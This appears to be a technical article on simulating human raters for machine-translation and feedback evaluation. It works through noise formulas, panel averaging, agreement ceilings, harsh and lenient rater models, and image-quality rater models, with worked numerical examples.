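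Nguyen and colleagues write that a translation averaging 50 can get ratings anywhere between 20 and 80 "with high probability", but under their formula the probability is about 63 per cent. The formula's two straight lines meet in a sharp peak at 50, where the real pattern may be rounder and lower.

### Where the model is weak

Nguyen and colleagues present this model under the heading "Experts Have High Variance", but their data came from non-experts. Experts do disagree, though probably less. Graham and colleagues report that in WMT's 2013 evaluation, κ between crowd workers ranged from 0.075 to 0.324 depending on the languages, and between translation researchers from 0.315 to 0.457. A simulation of expert raters should therefore probably use a λ below 1, but these figures don't determine the right value, because they come from ranking translations rather than scoring them.

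There is also a practical trap in the scale. The formula expects scores from 0 to 100, while Nguyen and colleagues define sentence-BLEU, their true score, as running from 0 to 1. Converted to that range, it becomes:

σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.0002 if s is below 0.5

σ(s) = 0.67 − 0.67s if s is 0.5 or more

Forgetting to convert scores from the 0–1 scale to the formula's 0–100 scale makes little difference for a poor translation. A score of 0.38 gives a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.24. The error is much larger for good translations, because the formula's falling line starts at 50 and no unconverted score reaches it. A score of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.56 instead of 0.067, so the best translations get the most noise.

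Converting the units doesn't make a BLEU score equivalent to an average human rating, though. The model gives the thunderstorm headline the scatter for a human average of 38 because the headline's BLEU score is 0.38. If readers' ratings of the headline actually averaged 80, the same formula would give a scatter of 13.4, not 24.3.

Errors of this kind are likely to be common. Graham and colleagues compared metrics with human scores for 840 Spanish–English translations, where each human score was the average of at least 15 ratings. A version of sentence-BLEU had a correlation of 0.465 with the human scores, so it accounted for only about 22 per cent of their variation and is a poor guide to which translations people would agree about. An experimenter with some human ratings could estimate the average rating for each BLEU score and then look up the scatter for that rating. This would correct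 the general level of the noise, but not the errors for individual sentences.

The noise depends only on the score. Two translations that score 38 get the same amount of noise, even if one contains an obvious mistake and the other is ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that real noise probably depends on the input as well. Their plot shows a wide range of standard deviations for translations with middling averages, which the formula replaces with a single line. Graham and colleagues likewise expected the spread of ratings to vary considerably between translations. The model therefore accounts for translations that are hard to rate only to the extent that they get middling scores.

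The simulation doesn't track individual raters either. It draws each rating afresh, as if from a new person, so it cannot include a reader who always dislikes literal translations or one who is erratic. Nguyen and colleagues suggest modelling individual raters as future work.

### Averaging over several raters

Because each draw is independent, the model makes it easy to simulate a panel. Suppose k people rate a translation and the learner receives their average. Each rating has variance σ(s)². The variances of independent ratings add, so the sum of the k ratings has variance kσ(s)². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k²:

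kσ(s)² / k² = σ(s)² / k

An average of independent normal draws is also normal, with the same centre s. The average of k simulated raters therefore has the same distribution as one simulated rater at λ = 1/k, so a simulation at λ = 0.2 represents the average rating of a panel of five.

The table shows this for the six values of λ that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

| λ | Equivalent panel | Standard deviation at s = 38 |
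|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 raters | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 5 raters | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 raters | 17.2 |
| 1 | 1 rater | 24.3 |
| 2 | none | 34.4 |
| 5 | none | 54.3 |

Five raters reduce the standard deviation by a little over half, and halving it again would take another fifteen. Values of λ above 1 describe raters less reliable than the crowd workers. At λ = 5, the standard deviation for the headline exceeds 48.5, the maximum possible for real ratings with an average of 38, so that setting is useful only as a stress test.

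A 2015 experiment by Graham and colleagues allows a good check of whether real raters' errors cancel as neatly as simulated ones. They collected 40 usable ratings for each of 280 Spanish–English translations, then repeated the collection. This took about 64,000 ratings, including checks and ratings from discarded workers. They standardised the ratings, averaged N of them for each translation in each collection, and calculated how closely the two sets of averages correlated.

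With single ratings, the correlation was 0.41. If errors are independent, this one number determines all the others. Let V be the variance of the true scores and W the variance of a single rater's error. The correlation between two sets of averages of N ratings is then:

V / (V + W/N)

Setting this equal to 0.41 at N = 1 makes W about 1.44 times V, so a single rating contains more error than information. The last column of the next table uses that ratio.

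| Ratings averaged | Correlation found | Correlation expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The very close fit supports treating λ = 1/k as a panel of k people. However, standardising had already removed each worker's general severity, so unstandardised ratings might not fit as well.

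The panel also has to consist of different people. Suppose that, of the headline's variance of about 590, 350 comes from lasting differences between raters and 240 from each rater's day-to-day changes. (These shares are invented.) Averaging ratings from five different people reduces the variance to 118. Averaging five ratings from one person reduces only the 240, to 48, so the total variance is 398 and the standard deviation is about 20, not much below the original 24.3. A website that collects many ratings from a few enthusiastic users therefore reduces the noise less than if each rating came from a different user.

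### The ceiling on agreement

Noise in human ratings also limits how well any metric can appear to perform. Even a metric that always returned the true score would differ from the human ratings. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out this limit for programs that grade students' essays.

Uto assumes that each human score is the essay's true score plus an independent error. The reliability of an average of several raters is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores:

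reliability = V / (V + W/k)

This is the same expression as before, because two independent averages correlate only through the true scores they share. A perfect grader has no error of its own, so it does better than a second panel would. Its covariance with the average rating is V, and dividing this by the two standard deviations gives:

highest possible correlation = V / (√V × √(V + W/k)) = √reliability

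For the Spanish–English translations, the reliability of a single rating was 0.41, so the best possible metric would reach a correlation of 0.64 with single ratings. This limit rises to 0.88 for the average of five people's ratings and to about 0.96 for the average of fifteen.

This lets us estimate how much of a poor correlation comes from rater noise. The version of sentence-BLEU that scored 0.465 was compared with averages of at least fifteen ratings, where the limit was about 0.96, so rater noise explains very little of why it disagreed with people. Against single ratings, the same metric would probably have scored about 0.31, and a researcher might have judged it far too harshly.

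Uto applied the method to two collections of essays, with two human scores per essay. The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For well-calibrated scores, it has nearly the same ceiling as the correlation.

| | ASAP (school essays) | ELLIPSE (English learners) |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
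| Program as accurate as one human rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Perfect program | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Standard neural grader (BERT) | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published grader | 0.817 | 0.685 |

All the figures are averages over essay topics or aspects of writing, and every row except the first measures agreement with the two raters' combined score. On the English learners' essays, both programs score higher than the agreement between two humans, which researchers have often treated as the most a program could achieve. The average of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone and so easier to agree with, which means this result doesn't show that the programs judge essays better than people do. The stronger programs do exceed the level expected of a single human rater, but the comparison is not exact because the studies that introduced them used slightly different scores or test essays.

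Uto also tested the formula on simulated ratings, made by adding normal noise to a true score between 0 and 10, rounding the result and keeping it within the scale. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2, a perfect grader reached 0.890 and the formula predicted 0.901. Unlike the 2017 translation raters, the simulated raters were equally noisy at every score before rounding.

The ceiling applies to Nguyen and colleagues' simulated raters too. The previous section used five imaginary translations with true scores of 0.12, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.73. These scores have a variance of 426 on the 100-point scale, and the model's average noise variance for them at λ = 1 is 394. The reliability is therefore 0.52, and a single set of simulated ratings should correlate at about 0.72 with the true scores. At λ = 0.2 the expected correlation rises to 0.92.

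Rater disagreement also limits how well a metric can score on comparisons between translations. In the WMT 2013 data, raters compared the same two Czech–English translations twelve times. Four preferred one, two preferred the other and six called it a tie. A metric must rank one translation above the other, so it will contradict at least two of these judgements. Graham and colleagues calculated that such contradictions limited the best possible score on WMT's version of Kendall's τ to between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the languages.

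All these calculations assume that raters' errors are independent. Uto points out that if raters share a bias, averaging will not remove it, and a perfect program may fall short of the formula's prediction. The Mechanical Turk workers could easily have shared a bias, since they all compared the machine translation with the same reference and none saw the original sentence. If the reference translator had left something out, a machine translation that included it would have looked wrong to every worker, and collecting more ratings would not have corrected the mistake.

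## Harsh and lenient raters: bending the scale

A single rater can also err consistently in one direction. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had four people score product designs by 148 student teams on originality, usefulness and detail. The raters did not know which teams had used a language model. The researchers combined the marks into one score, which could range from about 1 to 7.7.

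| Rater | Occupation | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Industry expert | 3.05 | 1.24 |
| B | Doctoral researcher | 4.19 | 0.92 |
| C | Doctoral researcher | 5.10 | 0.74 |
| D | Industry expert | 5.36 | 0.97 |

In this small group, the harshest and the most lenient rater were both industry experts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues treated harshness and leniency as habits of non-experts.

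### How raters can correlate and still not agree

The four raters' average scores for each team correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so the raters ranked the teams in broadly similar orders. But Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was only 0.03.

Both results can hold because correlation ignores a rater's general level and α does not. For scores like these, α is:

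α = 1 − (average squared difference between ratings of the same output) / (average squared difference between any two ratings)

Suppose a harsh rater gives three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives the same outputs 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between their ratings is 1. But the two ratings of each output have a squared difference of 4, which is also the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from all six, so α is 0.

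Much the same happened with the product designs. Huang and colleagues estimated a variance of 1.089 for differences in severity, 0.292 for real differences between teams and between proposals combined, and 0.629 for unexplained disagreement. Two raters' scores for the same proposal should therefore have an average squared difference of 2 × (1.089 + 0.629), or 3.44. For two scores picked at random from the whole study, the average squared difference should be about 3.48, because a quarter of such pairs come from the same rater and severity adds nothing to their difference. That makes α about 0.01, close to the reported figure.

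Severity did little harm in this study because every rater scored every team. Rater A's low marks lowered all the teams' averages equally, so they cancelled out when Huang and colleagues compared one group of teams with another. On a translation website, by contrast, each user rates only a few translations, so a translation looks worse if it happens to be rated by a harsh user.

### Whether severity stays the same

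Model judges also differ in severity, and their instructions can make them harsher or more lenient. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) had four language models score, from 0 to 100, AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients. The lenient, moderate and strict instructions differed in how much detail a recommendation needed for full marks. Compared with the lenient instruction, the moderate one lowered scores by 1.17 points on average and the strict one by 2.15.

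Gemma-4 scored about 13 points higher than Qwen-3.5 on average, a difference six times as large as the effect of the strict instruction.

These differences also depended on whether the judge had a rubric, a list of what a good recommendation for that patient should contain. The gap between scores under lenient and strict instructions was 1.3 to 3.5 points without a rubric, depending on the judge, and 4.2 to 8.2 points with one. Gemma-4's leniency relative to Qwen-3.5 mostly disappeared with a rubric, and on several questions Gemma-4 was harsher. Judges with a rubric also marked each item on the list from 0 to 2 instead of choosing a number out of 100. Either the list or the different scoring procedure could explain the result, but a judge that is lenient on one scoring form is not necessarily lenient on another.

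Raters could become harsher or more lenient as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained stress may alter which chatbot replies a rater prefers. If each rater's state varied independently around a stable average, the effects would behave like extra noise and shrink as ratings accumulated. But if many raters work under the same distressing conditions for months, their judgements could all shift in one direction, and collecting more ratings would not correct the shift.

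Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, five predictions that would test it and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from ranking chatbot replies. The hypothesis is plausible, but it gives an experimenter no figure for how much severity should drift.

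### The power function

Nguyen and colleagues' model of severity is simpler than any of this. Each simulated rater has a fixed rater skew, ρ, and raises the true score s to that power:

pert(s; ρ) = s^ρ

A rater with ρ above 1 is harsh, and one with ρ below 1 is lenient, or "motivational" in their terms. At ρ = 1 the score does not change. The adjustment is not random, so a rater always gives the same translation the same rating.

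The thunderstorm headline from the first section has a true score of 0.38. A rater with ρ = 2 gives it 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14, and a rater with ρ = 0.5 gives it the square root of 0.38, or 0.62.

| True score | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
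| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

For any ρ above 0, a better translation still gets a higher rating, so harsh and lenient raters put translations in the same order and would choose the same one from any pair. However, ρ does change the gaps between ratings. Raising ρ from 1 to 4 shrinks the gap between translations with true scores of 0.3 and 0.5 from 0.2 to about 0.05, but widens the gap between translations with true scores of 0.7 and 0.9 from 0.2 to 0.42.

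A harsh rater therefore barely distinguishes bad translations from mediocre ones but clearly separates good from excellent. Lenient raters do the opposite. At ρ = 0.25, any translation with a score of 0.7 or higher gets a rating above 0.9. This matters for a learner that maximises its average rating, because on a harsh scale one excellent and one poor translation can average a higher rating than two decent ones.

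Nguyen and colleagues write that at ρ = 4 a score of 0.3 falls to "less than 0.08". This is true, but 0.3 to the fourth power is 0.0081, about a tenth of that bound, so they may have dropped a zero. The smaller number supports their point better, because most of their systems' translations have low true scores, and a rater with ρ = 4 gives nearly all of those a score close to zero.

The curve always leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged, so even the harshest simulated rater gives a perfect translation full marks, although some real raters never give full marks.

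### Which values of ρ are realistic

Nguyen and colleagues tested seven values of ρ from 0.25 to 4. They fitted their noise formula to human ratings, but they did not derive these values from data. They cite earlier research on reinforcement learning and recommender systems as evidence that non-experts tend to fall into a harsh group and a motivational one, but they don't estimate how harsh or motivational these groups are.

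The product-design scores give a rough estimate of ρ for real raters. Rescaled to 0–1, the four raters' overall average is 0.51, rater A's is 0.30 and rater D's is 0.65. Taking the overall average as the true score gives a ρ of about 1.8 for rater A and about 0.6 for rater D. Values of 2 and 0.5 are therefore believable for real people, while 4 and 0.25 look extreme. Telling a model judge to be strict has a much weaker effect, lowering an average of about 77 by two points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 1.1.

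However, one number cannot fully describe a rater. Rater D's scores varied considerably more than rater C's, but their averages were similar, so they would get similar values of ρ and the power function would give them similar spreads.

### Three other models of severity

The simplest alternative is a constant shift, which subtracts the same amount from every score. A rater with a shift of 0.1 gives the headline a score of 0.28. The gaps between scores stay the same size, except where the simulation has to cut scores off at the end of the scale. A translation with a true score of 0.05 would get −0.05, so the simulation gives it 0, as it does every other translation with a true score below 0.1.

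*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 30 members of the public scoring 1,000 items for harmfulness. The simulation drew a constant shift for each rater from a normal distribution and added it to the true harmfulness of every item before converting the result to a grade. The paper also tested raters who lowered some of their higher grades. These raters still gave higher grades to more harmful items, but their grades separated safe from unsafe items less well. On a scale with few grades, harshness can therefore discard information even when it preserves the general order.

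Mishra and colleagues point out that researchers often model each rater as stretching or compressing the scale as well as shifting it. They add that real differences in how people use a scale are often more complicated than either this model or a shift-only model allows.

**A rater term in a many-facet Rasch model.** Educational testing has a more elaborate model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) credits to Linacre's work of 1989. It gives the probability of each grade and does not change a score directly. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that people and language models have rated on a five-grade scale:

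log [P(grade k + 1) / P(grade k)] = θ − β − δ − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the summary.
- β is the severity of the rater. (The original equation uses ρ, which here already means the power.)
- δ is how hard it is to get high grades on the aspect under judgement, such as fluency.
- τₖ is how hard it is to move from grade k to the next one.

Suppose an average rater, with β = 0, is equally likely to give a certain summary a 3 or a 4. The odds of a 4 against a 3 are 1 to 1, and their logarithm is 0. For a rater with β = 1, the logarithm is −1 and the odds fall to 0.37, so when this rater gives the summary a 3 or a 4, the grade is a 4 only 27 per cent of the time. For any other pair of adjacent grades, this rater's odds of giving the higher one are also 0.37 times the average rater's.

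Severity here never moves a rating off the scale, and it has less effect near both ends. With thumbs up and thumbs down, a harsh rater with β = 1 approves 27 per cent of the outputs that an average rater would approve half the time, and 97 per cent of those that an average rater would approve 99 per cent of the time.

The model's main advantage is that researchers can estimate quality and severity together, even if each rater has seen a different set of outputs. This works only if the sets overlap. If Anna rates one set of translations, Ben rates another and nothing connects the two sets, low marks from Anna could mean either that she is harsh or that the translations she rated were bad.

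It usually assumes that a rater is equally severe with everyone and that this severity stays the same throughout the work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* criticises both assumptions, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's stressed raters would violate the second.

The word "severe" can also mislead. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to hate speech, where a higher grade means a more hateful comment. A severe rater in that study is reluctant to call a comment hateful, which most people would describe as lenient. It helps to check what a high score means in each study before comparing severity across them.

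**Personal thresholds.** The section on coarse scales described raters who each have their own threshold for four stars. In 2025, Mishra and colleagues simulated 30 trained safety raters with similar personal thresholds, who could only mark an item safe or unsafe. The program drew a percentile between 50 and 90 for each rater, who then marked every item below that percentile safe and the rest unsafe. A rater could therefore mark as few as a tenth of the items unsafe or as many as half. All the raters ranked the items in the same order and differed only in their thresholds.

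### What standardisation removes

Standardisation, which subtracts a rater's mean and divides by the rater's standard deviation, is a common remedy for differences in severity. If a rater turns every true score s into a + bs, where b is positive, the rater's mean is a + bm and the standard deviation is bd, where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the true scores. Then:

(a + bs − a − bm) / (bd) = (s − m) / d

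Both a and b cancel out, so standardisation removes any constant shift or stretching of the ratings, provided none have hit the ends of the scale.

It cannot undo a power curve, because subtracting and dividing are linear operations that change the level and spread of the ratings but do not remove the bend. The table shows this for the five imaginary translations from earlier sections, whose true scores average 0.38.

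| True score | Standardised true score | After a shift of −0.1 | After ρ = 2 | After ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −1.26 | −1.26 | −0.94 | −1.45 |
| 0.25 | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.55 |
| 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.73 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.54 |

The last two columns are much closer to each other than the original ratings were, so standardisation helps. But the worst translation still gets −0.94 from the harsh rater and −1.45 from the lenient one.

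Taking logarithms and then standardising undoes a power curve exactly, because the logarithm of s^ρ is ρ × log s and standardising removes the factor ρ. This works in a simulation without noise, but it is risky with real ratings, because a rating of 0 has no logarithm and small errors near 0 become very large. If all the raters have scored the same outputs, replacing ratings with ranks is safer, though it discards the sizes of the gaps between ratings.

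Standardisation also fails to remove personal thresholds. For example, one of the simulated safety raters marks half of all items unsafe and another marks a tenth. Standardisation turns the first rater's "unsafe" into +1 and the second's into +3. An item at the 70th percentile of harmfulness gets +1 from the first and −0.33 from the second, so they still disagree about it. Giving more weight to the second rater's "unsafe" makes some sense, since that rater says it less often.

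| Model of severity | What a harsh rater does | Does standardisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Lowers every score by the same amount | Yes, unless scores reach the end of the scale |
| Power function | Lowers middling scores most, leaves 0 and 1 alone | No, only the change in level and spread |
| Many-facet Rasch | Lowers the odds of each higher grade | Not exactly; fitting the model estimates severity directly |
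| Personal thresholds | Demands more for each grade | No |

Even when raters differ only by a constant shift, standardisation assumes that they have seen outputs of similar quality. If one rater scores only excellent translations and another only terrible ones, both will average 0 after standardisation, which removes the real difference in quality. Likewise, standardising two batches of ratings separately would hide any improvement in the system's average rating between them.

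Adjusting for severity also can't reconcile raters who disagree about what is good. Huang and colleagues had ten language models score the product designs as well, and standardised each model's scores before averaging them. The human raters placed teams that had AI help early 0.59 standard deviations above teams that had it late, while the models placed them 0.08 below.

### When severity looks like noise

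A researcher who doesn't know who gave which rating can mistake severity for random disagreement. For example, half of a website's users might have ρ = 2 and the other half ρ = 0.5, with no randomness in anyone's ratings. The headline gets 0.14 from every harsh user and 0.62 from every lenient one, so its ratings average 0.38 and have a standard deviation of 0.24. The noise formula that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to human ratings also gives a standard deviation of 0.24 at that score.

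This match is a coincidence. At a true score of 0.2, the two groups give ratings of 0.04 and 0.45, which have a standard deviation of 0.20, but the fitted formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.13.

| True score | Mean of the mixed pool | Standard deviation of the pool | Fitted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
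| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The mixed pool's ratings vary too much for poor translations and too little for middling ones. Although the pool has equal numbers of harsh and lenient users, its average equals the true score only at 0, about 0.382 and 1. Below 0.382 the lenient users raise scores by more than the harsh users lower them, and above it the harsh users have the larger effect.

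Severity can be separated from noise by following individual raters across many outputs, because a harsh user is harsh every time, while random errors change from one translation to the next. In the product-design study, severity accounts for 63 per cent of the variance between different raters' scores for the same proposal (1.089 of 1.718). An analyst who didn't know which rater gave each score would have seen all of this variance as noise.

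Mistaking one for the other causes practical problems. Collecting more ratings from the same users would not correct their severity, and the average can shift when the mix of users changes. If lenient users grew from half the pool to 70 per cent, the headline's average would rise from 0.38 to 0.47 with no change in the translation.

An experimenter can also count severity twice, because the fitted noise probably already includes differences between harsh and lenient workers. Giving half the simulated raters ρ = 2 and half ρ = 0.5, then adding the full fitted noise to their ratings, would raise the headline's standard deviation from 0.24 to about 0.30, so the simulated raters would disagree more than the real ones.

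## Building a complete simulated rater and fitting it to data

Nguyen and colleagues tested rounding, noise and skew separately. A user giving a star rating combines all three, because the same person can be harsh, be less patient than the day before and have only five grades to choose from. Computer-vision researchers have simplified in a similar way. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which proposes a measure of agreement between people who label images, criticises earlier simulations for imitating only one kind of labelling error, or a simple combination, and for spreading the errors uniformly. Its own simulation takes error patterns from datasets that several people labelled.

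### From a true score to a grade

The experimenter first chooses a granularity g, a rater variance λ and a range of values of ρ for the pool of raters. Each rating then takes five steps:

1. Draw a rater, with a personal ρ.
2. Apply the rater's severity: t = s^ρ.
3. Add noise: u = t + √λ × σ(t) × z, where z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Clip to the scale: replace u with 0 if it is below 0, and with 1 if it is above 1.
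5. Round to the nearest multiple of 1/g.

A convenient way to draw ρ is to sample its logarithm from a normal distribution centred on 0, which makes ρ = 2 and ρ = 0.5 equally likely.

Suppose a rater with ρ = 1.5 scores the thunderstorm headline, whose true score is 0.38, on a five-star form (g = 4). Severity lowers the score to 0.38^1.5, or 0.234. The fitted noise at that level has a standard deviation of 0.150. This noise probably already includes some differences in severity between workers, so this example sets λ to 0.5, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.106. The table shows three possible draws of z.

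| z | After noise | After clipping | Grade | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −0.020 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.5 | 3 |

Over many draws, this rater gives the headline two stars 76 per cent of the time, one star 15 per cent and three stars 9 per cent.

A simulated rater should keep the same ρ for every output they grade. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for language-model judges, simulates annotators who each have a personal bias towards certain labels, and varies how many items each one labels. Every item gets six labels. At one extreme, six annotators label all the items. At the other, 1,200 annotators label one item each, so a personal bias looks the same as noise.

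### Why the order matters

Raising a score to the power ρ is only safe when the score is zero or more. If noise were added first and produced a rating of −0.04, simulating a lenient rater with ρ = 0.5 would mean taking the square root of −0.04, which is not a real number. Python's ordinary arithmetic returns a complex number, and the NumPy library returns "not a number". A harsh rater with ρ = 2 causes an error that is harder to notice. Squaring −0.2 gives 0.04, while squaring 0.1 gives 0.01, so the worse rating ends up higher.

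Clipping between the noise and the power prevents both errors, but the order of noise and severity still affects the result. For the headline with ρ = 2 and λ = 1, applying severity first gives an average rating of 0.15 before rounding, and applying noise first gives 0.20. The average of a squared number equals the square of its average plus its variance, so adding noise before squaring raises a harsh rater's average. A rater with ρ = 2 then has the average expected of a rater with ρ = 1.66.

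Adding noise before severity models a rater who misjudges the translation and then marks it harshly, while applying severity first models one who judges it correctly but chooses marks erratically. Both are plausible, but applying severity first keeps the rater's average close to s^ρ, which makes ρ easier to interpret and estimate.

The noise in step 3 depends on t, the score after severity is applied, because a rater who marks near the bottom of the scale has little room to vary. For a rater with ρ = 2, the headline's score drops from 0.38 to t = 0.14. If the noise were based on 0.38 instead, 28 per cent of this rater's marks would fall below zero, compared with 6 per cent under the algorithm.

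The fitted line gives a standard deviation of −0.0002 at a score of 0, and NumPy's normal generator raises an error for negative standard deviations. At ρ = 4, the standard deviation is negative for every translation with a true score below about 0.13. Code should replace negative values with 0.

Rounding has to come last because the final rating must be one of the form's grades. If rounding came first on a thumbs-up/thumbs-down form, the headline's score would become 0, where the fitted noise is practically zero, so the headline would get a thumbs down every time.

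### What clipping does to the ratings

Below the middle of the scale, the fitted standard deviation is about 0.64 times the true score. Zero is therefore about 1.56 standard deviations below the true score, so about 6 per cent of ratings fall below zero, whether the true score is 5 or 45 out of 100. For true scores of 50 or more, about 7 per cent of ratings exceed 100.

Nguyen and colleagues do not mention clipping in their paper, so anyone repeating the experiment has to decide how to handle ratings that fall outside the scale. The table shows the effect of clipping on a scale from 0 to 100.

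| True score | λ | Below 0 | Above 100 | Change in mean | Standard deviation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 5.9% | 0.5% | +0.6 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0 | 33.5 | 29.5 |
| 75 | 1 | 0% | 6.8% | −0.5 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| 38 | 5 | 24% | 13% | +4.3 | 54.3 | 36.5 |

At λ = 1, the means barely change. At λ = 5, more than a third of the headline's ratings are 0 or 100, and clipping removes much of the extra noise the experimenter meant to add. Clipping also makes the scatter too small, because Nguyen and colleagues fitted their lines to real ratings already between 0 and 100.

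Redrawing any rating that falls outside the scale is worse for the mean, since it raises the headline's average by 2.7 points. It is better to replace the bell curve with a beta distribution, which stays within the scale and can match both the mean and the standard deviation. Saupe, Rusek and colleagues (2024) fitted this distribution, among others, to ratings of images and videos in *Maximum entropy and quantized metric models for absolute category ratings*. With the 2017 noise and a true score of 50, the beta distribution is U-shaped, with most ratings near the two ends, as real ratings might be (see the section on disagreement).

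### Noise before rounding recovers information

If raters give a thumbs up only above a threshold of 0.5 and there is no noise, translations scoring 0.30 and 0.38 both get a thumbs down from every rater, so no number of ratings would show which is better. With noise, both sometimes cross the threshold, and the better one does so more often.

| λ | Thumbs up at 0.30 | Thumbs up at 0.38 | Difference in percentage points |
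|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 24% | 17 |
| 1 | 15% | 31% | 16 |
| 2 | 23% | 36% | 13 |
| 5 | 32% | 41% | 9 |

Engineers use the same technique, called dithering, when they add noise to a sound or picture before reducing it to a few levels. A moderate amount of noise works best, because too little rarely moves a score over the threshold and too much pushes both percentages towards 50.

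At λ = 1, recovering the information would take many ratings, about 50 of each translation before the difference was twice its standard error. The formula also exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it gives the better translation more scatter as well as a higher centre. If both had the headline's scatter, the translation scoring 0.30 would get a thumbs up 21 per cent of the time instead of 15 per cent.

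Noise also brings average grades closer to the average true score. The five imaginary translations from earlier sections have an average true score of 0.38. Rounding each score to a thumbs up or thumbs down gives an average of 0.20 without noise and 0.33 with noise at λ = 1.

A pool of raters who vary in severity can have the same effect. Even without noise, a rater whose ρ is between about 0.58 and 0.72 approves of the 0.38 translation and rejects the 0.30 one. That rater will give the same verdict every time, so the extra information comes from asking more people.

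The noise helps only if the true scores are on a finer scale than the grades. In Uto's essay simulation, the true scores were whole numbers from 0 to 10, so when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, rounding returned about 95 per cent of ratings to the true score.

### The model used for image-quality ratings

Researchers who study image and video compression often ask people to rate quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and they have a model that treats each rater as an individual. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, used it to test methods for detecting unreliable raters. The score that rater i gives image j, before rounding, is:

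S = q + b + v × z

- q is the true quality of image j.
- b is the bias of rater i, which is negative for a harsh rater.
- v is the inconsistency of rater i, the standard deviation of that person's noise.
- z is a new draw from the standard normal distribution for each rating.

The simulation rounds S to the nearest whole number, then clips it by raising anything below 1 to 1 and lowering anything above 5 to 5. Clipping before rounding would give the same grades because 1 and 5 are whole numbers; for example, a score of 5.7 becomes 5 in either order.

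For example, if a rater with a bias of −0.6 and an inconsistency of 0.7 scores an image with a true quality of 3.4, the scores centre on 2.8 before rounding. After rounding, the rater gives a 3 about 51 per cent of the time, a 2 about 30 per cent, a 4 about 15 per cent, and either a 1 or a 5 about 4 per cent.

Saupe took the values of q, b and v from KonIQ-10k, a dataset of 10,073 images rated by 1,257 people. Each simulated study used 30 of these raters and 20 of the images, chosen at random. Saupe also simulated ratings on a continuous scale and did not clip them, because only a negligible fraction fell outside the 1 to 5 range.

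### Estimating bias and inconsistency from real ratings

Nobody observes q, b or v directly. The method Saupe used comes from Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, who look for the values that make the observed ratings most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood. One of their two algorithms works by repeated averaging:

1. Take each image's average rating as a first estimate of its quality, and each rater's average distance above or below those averages as a first estimate of bias.
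2. Subtract the estimated quality and bias from every rating. The standard deviation of what remains for each rater is that rater's inconsistency.
3. Re-estimate each image's quality as a weighted average of its ratings, after subtracting each rater's bias. The weight is 1/v², so erratic raters count for less.
4. Re-estimate each rater's bias as the average difference between their ratings and the new qualities.
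5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the qualities stop changing.

Suppose two people rate an image 4 and 2, and have estimated biases of +0.5 and −0.5. Their corrected ratings are 3.5 and 2.5. If their inconsistencies are 0.5 and 1, their weights are 4 and 1, and the estimated quality is (4 × 3.5 + 2.5)/5, or 3.3.

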